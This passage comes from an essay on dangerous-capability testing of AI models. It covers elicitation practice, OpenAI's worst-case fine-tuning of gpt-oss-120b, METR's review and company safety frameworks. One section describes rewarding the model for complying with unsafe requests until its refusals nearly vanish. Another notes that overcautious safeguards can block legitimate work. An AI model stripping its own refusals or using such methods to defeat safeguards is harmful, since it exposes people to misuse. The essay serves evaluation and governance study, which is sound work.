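The fifth stage adds the best tools available in March, including a program for reading old handwriting. The fine-tuned model still reads none of 1,000 letters correctly, so by the rule of three its true reading rate is probably below 0.3%. It completes about half the records when it has a transcript, so its success rate on the whole task is probably below 0.15% per letter. A user with 20 letters would then have at most a 3% chance of getting a correct record. Because a model can reach the right answer without going through the tested steps, the developer also repeats the 569 complete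 trials with the fine-tuned model and its tools, and all of them fail.

### The margin and the expiry date

The developer can now say that the safety claim holds until some tool can read about 1.05% of the letters, because the fine-tuned model would then catalogue half of those and reach the 0.53% limit. That reading rate is about three and a half times the highest rate compatible with the March tests. Stating the margin as a reading rate is more useful than giving only the ratio, because anyone can test a new handwriting program against it. It also shows how thin the protection is, since a perfect program would let the fine-tuned model catalogue half the letters.

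The last stage sets an expiry date, say six months away, and lists the events that require a new test sooner:

- a handwriting program reads more than 1% of the letters
- the developer trains the model further
- the developer lets users fine-tune the model or download its weights, if the earlier tests didn't allow for this
- typical users start to bring more than about 70 letters each, at which point a success rate of 0.15% would reach the 10% risk limit

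Suppose somebody publishes a program in June that reads 30% of the letters. The model's weights haven't changed, but the fine-tuned model now completes about 15% of the records, and a user with 20 letters has a 96% chance of getting at least one correct record. The March result was correct for the tools it covered, but the developer can no longer rely on it.

### Elicitation practice at AISI

Most of these stages depend on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. AISI found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, so it drew up a checklist for elicitation experiments. The checklist covers choosing a baseline and a type of analysis, running a pilot study, and avoiding data leakage, where information from the test gets into the material used to develop the method.

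A search for better prompts can easily exaggerate what a model can do if the winning prompt isn't tested on separate tasks. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%. The best-scoring prompt will succeed on about 9 of its 50 tasks on average, nearly double the true rate. Testing that prompt again on fresh tasks would correct the error.

AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. This also helps readers judge the successes, because a prompt that worked is less impressive if 19 others failed.

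Other items on the checklist guard against underestimating the model. Testers look for "egregious failures" and fix them, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the full range of prompting techniques. These checks matter a great deal when a test draws conclusions from zero successes, because if a badly configured tool crashes every run, 569 failures are no more informative than one. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms, which a working group coordinates.

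### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI applied several of these stages to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it released in August 2025. The released version refuses harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned a nearly finished copy for harm, as an attacker might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

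Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero, and the model could still do well on general benchmarks.

For biology, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning and gave it a web browser. The training data included published question sets, OpenAI's own data and laboratory procedures to which another OpenAI model, o3, had added mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which finding a hidden string proves success. The model worked at a computer terminal and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

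The main point of comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI uses "High" for a capability that significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | Below o3 on the professional puzzles; both scored zero on simulated networks without hints |
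| Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the original | Large gains on many tests, partly because it no longer refused | A slight gain on the professional puzzles, within the margin of error |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |

The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, removing refusals couldn't help because the original model had never refused these tasks. Browsing hardly helped either. In 74% of cases the model didn't try to browse, and what it found helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon.

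Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose the best of several possible next actions. Neither raised the cybersecurity scores by more than four points. They then fitted a curve to the scores for repeated attempts. The curve suggested that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could probably make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden in a live system probably could not.

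OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do with open models in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This is reasonable evidence about the risk added by the release. However, Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models in the same way. If they had, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's lead over them would probably have been smaller.

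The study is weaker evidence about the upper limit of what anyone could do with gpt-oss. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were basic, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data. Better scaffolds might have helped with the poor time management and tool use that caused many cybersecurity attempts to fail. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

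### METR's review

METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and published its account in October 2025. It had seen an early draft with results from a different model, o4-mini, along with details of the training data and records of test runs. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted.

Some of the changes clearly improved the test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added procedures with deliberate mistakes to the training data after METR asked for examples closer to that benchmark. It adopted five of the seven suggestions on elicitation, but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

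METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High" capability. ProtocolQA seemed especially important because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that METR considered. If o3 was below "High" only because of ProtocolQA, a model slightly better than o3 might cross the threshold. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot tell how far either model was from the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

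The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise, or what might happen if an attacker had more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the paper's draft and final versions. The review is therefore useful evidence that the elicitation improved, but not an independent judgement that the model was safe.

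### What the frameworks require

Company safety frameworks set out when a developer should run such tests and how it should act on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific rules on elicitation. Testers should approximate what the expected attacker could get from the model. To do this, they should use the model's highest settings, a version that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should also fine-tune the model. The framework treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

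Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on regular reports that present an overall argument. A Risk Report must cover the evidence about capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, states that a model that reaches a tracked level triggers assessment and safeguards before it reaches a critical level.

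The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers the most capable models. METR (2025) offers a template for company policies based on the code, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the code and with California law. The last row of the table shows how these two documents apply the code.

| Framework | Elicitation effort | Safety margin | New tests or reports |
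|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | A reasoned assessment of the remaining risk, with no fixed buffer | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | What the expected attacker could achieve, including fine-tuning if the weights will be public | Results count as a lower bound, with no fixed buffer | New frontier models, and major changes such as releasing weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding significant features |
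| Google DeepMind | Early-warning evaluations and a broader analysis of capabilities | Tracked levels below the critical ones | Checks throughout the model's life |
| EU code, as applied by METR and OpenAI | Qualified teams, adequate resources and rigorous evaluations | "Appropriate safety margins" | Updated model reports, and a record of foreseeable conditions that could undermine the safety case |

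Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer, so that a model would stay below the dangerous level even if its scale grew sixfold. The company dropped both figures in 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation, such as written reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.

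Removing an arbitrary number is defensible, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. Anthropic saw little immediate risk in the missing buffer predictions because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it expected that numerical predictions might become necessary. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A developer could still give a margin for individual dangerous tasks, as in the archive example, by naming the step that prevents success and the improvement that would remove that barrier.

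The rules on retesting also leave gaps. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no further safeguards for a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model that was below "High", unless there is reason to expect a significant gain. This avoids much unnecessary work, but a little training on the missing step can turn failure into success on one dangerous task while barely changing general scores. The developer may have no reason to suspect the gain until it tests that task.

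Under OpenAI's framework, a new feature in its own product can trigger a test. For tools that other people build, OpenAI promises only to monitor advances in elicitation and reassess its evaluations "as needed". Anthropic's separate analyses are triggered mainly by new or more capable models. Its regular reports could take account of an outside tool, but possibly several months after the tool appeared. A published list of the tools that would trigger a test for each important task would close part of this gap.

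These texts may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds.

### The costs of caution

More elicitation produces more false alarms. A tester may overfit a prompt to the test, supply a hint that contains the answer, or fine-tune a model that users will reach only through a monitored website. In the archive example, giving the model a correct transcript is a good way to test the other steps, but the resulting 50% would be a false alarm if the developer presented it as the model's ability with the tools available in March. False alarms can delay a useful model or lead to safeguards that block legitimate work, including defensive security work.

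Using a margin also means accepting some false alarms. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability, its highest level, in its forthcoming model Astra. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had concluded from further tests that Astra met the threshold when it had the right tools and access. This early warning was justified, but one case can't show how often such warnings are right.

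Testing also takes a lot of resources, and testing too often can lower its quality. Anthropic originally tested every three months, then lengthened the interval to six because the shorter one led to rushed elicitation. Using a small test as the trigger for a full one can reduce the work. When a new handwriting program appears, the archive's testers could first try it on 300 letters. If it fails on all of them, its reading rate is probably below 1% and the old claim can stand for now. If it reads even one, they should repeat the larger test.

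Retesting helps most when the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights. If there were a 25% chance each year that someone would publish a good enough handwriting program, the chance of at least one within four years would be 68%. Putting an expiry date on the safety claim would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

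The same problem applies to gpt-oss. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity. Models like these could help people write better scaffolds and training data for gpt-oss than were available in August 2025. OpenAI could use them to repeat its worst-case test, but a worse result would come too late to prevent the release.

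OpenAI mainly addressed this problem by asking how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities of existing open models. If attackers can already download something equally capable, withholding one more model prevents little harm. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could still reach a dangerous level of capability. Developers therefore need an absolute limit on capability as well as a comparison with other models.

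Tests with simulated future tools should count for much more when a release cannot be reversed than when a model is hosted. They should cover only tools that are likely to appear while people are still using the weights, since almost any model looks dangerous with a perfect helper. A developer who expected a good handwriting program within a few years would have to base the decision about releasing the archive model on its 50% success rate with a transcript, even though every complete trial in March had failed.
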